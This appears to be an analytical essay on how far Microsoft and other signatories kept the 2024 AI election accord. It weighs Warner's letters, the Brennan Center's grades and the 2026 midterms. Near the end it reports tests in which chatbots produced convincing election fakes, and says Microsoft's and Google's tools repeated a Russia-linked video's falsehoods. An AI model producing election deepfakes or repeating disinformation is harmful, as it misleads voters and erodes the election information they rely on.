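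Users can appeal some of Microsoft's moderation decisions. Microsoft's digital safety site has a general appeals page, and the company's *Digital Safety Content Report* describes appeals against account actions in child abuse cases. But a general appeals route may not be the fast process Smith promised.

Microsoft publishes several transparency reports, including one on responsible AI and a set for individual services under EU law. In the four accounts, it also did not identify any of these as the annual report Smith had in mind.

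In its EU filing, Microsoft reported that LinkedIn had about 1,443 content moderators at the end of 2024, 180 of them in the EU. They handle every kind of harmful content, so the figure doesn't show how much effort went into election deepfakes. Microsoft also argued that misinformation doesn't spread much on LinkedIn because members post under their real identities, in front of colleagues and employers. If so, there may have been very few deepfakes to remove. Microsoft could easily have published the number removed, and a low one would have supported its argument.

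Microsoft Advertising has shown that such reporting is possible. It disclosed that in 2024 it rejected nearly 245,000 ads in response to 70,000 complaints, and reversed more than 1.5 million rejections after 72,000 appeals.

In the EU filing, Microsoft said it believed the accord had contributed to the limited impact of deceptive AI content on that year's European elections. The accord may have helped a little, but without figures on what the companies caught, it is equally plausible that few people tried to spread such content.

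### Tools and teams after 2024

Some of the work outlasted the accord. The AI for Good Lab was still developing its detector in mid-2025, and Microsoft researchers published their technical report on provenance in 2026. Microsoft says Bing took part in the EU code's rapid response system for elections in Germany, Romania, Portugal and Poland. The company still files reports under the code, most recently *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025.

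The status of the election-specific work is less certain. In March 2025, Microsoft still named its Democracy Forward Team, to which Masterson belonged, but by then it described the Content Integrity tools as a pilot meant primarily for the 2024 election cycle. None of these documents shows whether the tools, the team, MTAC or the reporting portal were still operating in 2026.

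## How outsiders judged the follow-through

Senator Mark Warner and the Brennan Center each tried to determine whether the signatories had kept their commitments. Both relied mostly on what the companies chose to tell them, so they could judge a company's reporting better than its conduct.

### Warner's nine questions

In May 2024, Warner told reporters it was time for AI companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*. In the same article, Dave Leichtman of Microsoft said he was confident the companies would meet their commitments and that he hoped the Brennan Center would agree once the election was over.

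On 14 May, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 26 signatories and gave them ten days to answer nine questions. His office published the full text in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked about provenance markers, detection tools, public education and work with journalists, candidates and election officials. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report it and how platforms shared information. He didn't ask how companies had assessed their models, which is the accord's second commitment. He also didn't ask how many fakes they had removed or how many people did the work.

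On 7 August, Senator Mark Warner's office published 20 replies from companies, along with his assessment, in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not replied. Warner found that many companies had clear policies and tested their models before release, but he saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcement. Few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it and get help. He saw little sustained work with local media, civic institutions and election officials. He was also "deeply concerned" that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful fakes.

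Warner didn't grade companies individually, but two of his criticisms clearly apply to Microsoft. It had quoted its ban on deceptive election content without saying how many people enforced it or what they had removed, and it had not committed to the common database he asked about. But Warner hadn't asked any company for staff numbers, so leaving them out is easier to excuse in Microsoft's May account than in its later ones.

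The complaint about reporting channels applies less to Microsoft, which had opened its portal in February. But the portal covered only fakes on Microsoft's own services. Warner was also thinking of older people targeted by fraudsters and teenagers whose classmates make fake nude images of them, and an election portal does little for either group.

Microsoft also had a partial answer on local engagement. In its notes on the company's reply, the Brennan Center lists support for election officials, an exercise in Arizona and discussions with associations of state officials. These efforts reached the people who run elections, but mostly at state level, whereas Warner wanted lasting relationships with local institutions. The notes contain nothing about risk assessments of Microsoft's models, so the company didn't earn even his praise for testing.

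### The Brennan Center's grades

Six months later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded all 27 signatories on the eight commitments. It used three sets of self-reports: the replies to Warner, the September 2024 updates on the accord's website, and answers to a request the center sent in December 2024.

For each set, they rated every commitment as met, partially met, or not met. They gave "met" when a company described specific actions across most of what the accord suggests, and "partially met" when its account was incomplete or vague. They marked a commitment "not applicable" where it made no sense for the company's products, as with content policies at the chip designer Arm. They then used each company's best rating on each commitment as its composite score.

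About 85% of companies gave Warner some information (apparently 22 of the 26 he wrote to, counting LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft's reply covered). Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only twelve answered the center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Microsoft was one of six that responded all three times, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, OpenAI and TikTok.

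The Brennan Center rated Microsoft as follows.

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Website update | Email, January 2025 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Met | Met | Partial | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Detection | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Addressing content | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Industry resilience | Met | Met | Partial | Met |
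| 6. Transparency | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 7. Civil society | Met | Partial | Met | Met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

In the composite rating, Microsoft met six commitments, partly met one and did not meet one. It lost marks on transparency because it had published no figures on how much deceptive AI election content it had removed.

Microsoft scored well, but Google and OpenAI did better, meeting all eight commitments. Meta and TikTok met six, as Microsoft did, and partially met the other two. TikTok's email included the kind of figure that Microsoft left out. TikTok wrote that, of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024, it had found more than 97% before anyone reported them. Outsiders can track this figure from quarter to quarter, but it isn't a detection rate, because it excludes the fakes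 that TikTok missed and the policies cover more than AI.

### Problems with the grades

Microsoft's composite is identical to its rating for the Warner reply because the two later accounts added nothing to its score. Someone who graded only the January 2025 email would have given Microsoft two "met" ratings instead of six. But the center had asked for information beyond what the companies had already provided, so Masterson had little reason to repeat old material. Keeping the best rating avoids penalizing a company for a short reply, but it also means that a company could answer well in May, do nothing for the rest of the year and keep its score.

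The label "not met" in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is misleading, because the center never used it to record that it had caught a company breaking a promise. According to the study's appendix, 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that filed no report, and the other 34.5% went to companies that filed one without addressing the commitment.

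This affects Microsoft's one outright failing grade, which was for assessing its models. Warner hadn't asked about assessments, and a month after the study came out, Microsoft told the EU that it had done election-related red-teaming and risk assessments for Bing. "Not reported" would therefore have been a fairer grade. Still, Microsoft had three chances to mention this work, and other companies mentioned theirs without a specific question from Warner. Google, for example, described its red-teaming in its first reply.

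OpenAI's perfect score shows that a single message could change a rating. The center rated OpenAI "not met" on assessing models after its reply to Warner and again after its website update. OpenAI then sent an email describing outside red-teamers, published evaluations and regular safety documents for its models, and the center changed the rating to "met". The center's notes on that part of the email contain nothing specific to elections. Yet when Meta reported "extensive red-teaming" without election examples, the center gave it only a partial rating.

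Google's grades have a similar oddity. The center gave Google's website update a partial rating on public awareness because it lacked specifics, but rated a later email "met" on the same commitment, even though the email only referred the center back to that update. Google's composite didn't change, because its reply to Warner had already earned full marks. Still, small differences between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

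A bigger weakness of the "met" ratings is that the center assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside information. On commitment 4, dealing with deceptive content, it credited Microsoft with a written ban and with links to voting information in Bing. The rating is consistent with the accord, which lists policies as one way to meet that commitment. But a written ban doesn't show that Microsoft enforced it, and missing evidence of enforcement was Warner's main complaint about the same set of replies.

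The center also rated LinkedIn and GitHub separately, because they had signed separately, and counted only passages in Microsoft's accounts that named them. It found that LinkedIn met two of the eight commitments, partly met one and did not meet five, while GitHub met one and did not meet seven. These scores are low partly because the subsidiaries got no credit for company-wide training or grants. Yet LinkedIn's labels counted towards Microsoft's grade on detection, while LinkedIn's gaps didn't count against Microsoft. The center rated LinkedIn "partial" on commitment 4 because it thought LinkedIn's efforts were not specific to deceptive election content. Most public posts on Microsoft's services are on LinkedIn, so that rating is probably more informative than the parent company's "met".

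The study is best read as a careful measure of what signatories disclosed. Microsoft did better than most, but its grades can't show whether its safeguards worked.

### What the critics wanted instead

The Brennan Center recommended that future accords include detailed reporting rules and a way for the public to verify compliance, since it didn't think better questionnaires would solve the problem. Signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. Civil society groups would also help write the accord and regularly evaluate what companies did under it.

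The pooled fund is the most useful idea here, because an auditor Microsoft hires directly has a reason to please it. An auditor with access to internal records could have counted the reports that reached the candidate portal and timed the replies. But companies would have to agree to all this, and those with the most to hide could refuse to sign. The center accepted that voluntary commitments can encourage good practice but also wanted enforceable regulation.

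Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, a February 2025 article, makes a more detailed case for disclosure. It recommends the Santa Clara Principles, transparency standards for social media companies that call for figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions. It also asks for steady staffing between elections, robust product testing and better access to data for independent researchers.

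Some evidence suggests that outside testing can improve a Microsoft product. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes research on chatbots before Germany's 2024 state elections. The group reports that its work substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, but that limits on data access greatly restricted its study of other chatbots. This is the group's own account of its influence, but testing that finds specific wrong answers gives a company something to fix, unlike a grade based on the company's own letter.

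### Whether the danger was real

Weak follow-through would matter less if deepfakes were never much of a threat in 2024. Smith told the Senate that September that AI interference was "less impactful than many had feared", and his critics did not seriously dispute this. The Brennan Center accepted that no direct evidence showed AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. Warner later wrote that the New Hampshire robocall and Russian media manipulation had largely failed to meaningfully affect the elections.

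The center replied that whether election outcomes changed is too narrow a test. It argued that AI was already eroding the information voters rely on, and that the tactics of 2024 were very likely only the beginning. Just Security lists examples from that year, including videos in which politicians seemed to support their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and confusion about whether recordings of politicians were real. It adds that Romania's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled the country's presidential election.

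Romania is the most serious of these cases because a court annulled an election result. But the court was responding to broader evidence of Russian interference, and an annulment doesn't show how many voters a fake persuaded. De Nadal and Jančárik's study of the Slovak recording is a useful model of caution because it weighed other explanations before assigning the clip any influence.

The center is right that a fake can do harm without deciding an election. A voter who stays home because of a cloned voice has lost the chance to vote, even if the same candidate wins. The center's claim about gradual erosion is harder to assess, because the study doesn't measure it.

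None of this shows that the accord kept the year quiet, because no company had to publish how many deceptive fakes people attempted or how many it stopped. Repeating the Center for Countering Digital Hate's February 2024 test in December, with the same 40 prompts, would have shown whether Image Creator had improved, though Microsoft might have improved it without the accord to protect its reputation.

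### After the accord expired

The commitments ran only through 2024. In February 2025, Just Security urged the companies to use that year's Munich conference to agree on something more lasting. There is little sign that they did. When Warner wrote to the industry again on 16 March 2026, he still described the 2024 accord, C2PA and a "patchwork of state laws" as some of the only meaningful protections in place before the US midterm elections.

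Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), lists Microsoft among the 17 recipients. They also included companies that had never signed the accord, such as Midjourney, Reddit and Canva. In 2024 Warner had asked what companies were doing, but this time he told them what he wanted:

- AI companies should attach provenance signals, including prominent visible watermarks, and use licence terms to make resellers keep such markers. Microsoft had left his earlier question about licence terms unanswered.
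- They should run "rapid-response" channels through which journalists and civil society groups could have suspicious media checked.
- Platforms should keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, especially media about elections.
- Both should look for impersonation campaigns themselves and promptly contact the victims.

The list is much more concrete than the accord, and an outsider could easily check several items on it. But Warner, by then vice chairman of the intelligence committee, only invited the companies to commit publicly to the measures, and he set no deadline. Microsoft doesn't appear to have made that commitment.

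By October, Warner was dissatisfied with technology companies' follow-through. *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he had written to 25 of them with 13 days left before the vote. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that senior Democrats wanted stronger safeguards from social media companies and AI developers.

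### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made campaign ads in 2024. For the 2026 midterms, it had found more than $137 million by 11 October, spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). More than 70% of the videos didn't disclose the use of AI. After the election, Deck (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put the total at $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

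These totals measure what campaigns spent promoting ads that contain AI-generated content, and many such ads wouldn't count as deceptive under the accord. Some used AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, which isn't a lie about a candidate even if it's unlabeled. Other ads were obvious jokes. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* describes an ad by Senator John Cornyn of Texas that set an attack on his primary opponent, Ken Paxton, to a parody of "Love Shack".

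Some ads came much closer to the accord's definition. In Massachusetts, a Republican candidate for governor released a radio ad in which a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice said things she had never said, and radio listeners have no picture to make them suspicious. Paxton's Senate campaign ran an ad showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico called the ad a lie, though the crayon suggests caricature. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI.

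The Brennan Center, which had earlier graded letters, moved on to testing products. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that Ahmed and his colleagues ran between February and August 2026, with follow-ups in October. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections, but every tool the team asked for fake media produced something convincing, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots couldn't recognise the fakes, even ones they had made themselves.

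Some safeguards also became stronger and others weaker within a few months. By October, ChatGPT was answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images. Company letters from the spring would have been out of date on both points.

Ahmed's examples come from products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Runway, so they don't measure Microsoft's performance. But they resemble the pictures of dumped ballots that Microsoft's Image Creator produced in February 2024.

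Microsoft's own tools failed more directly in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, a probably AI-made video falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Microsoft's and Google's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The accord targeted this kind of video. Even in 2024, it would not have covered a chatbot's written answer repeating the accusation, although a voter might trust that answer more than an anonymous clip.
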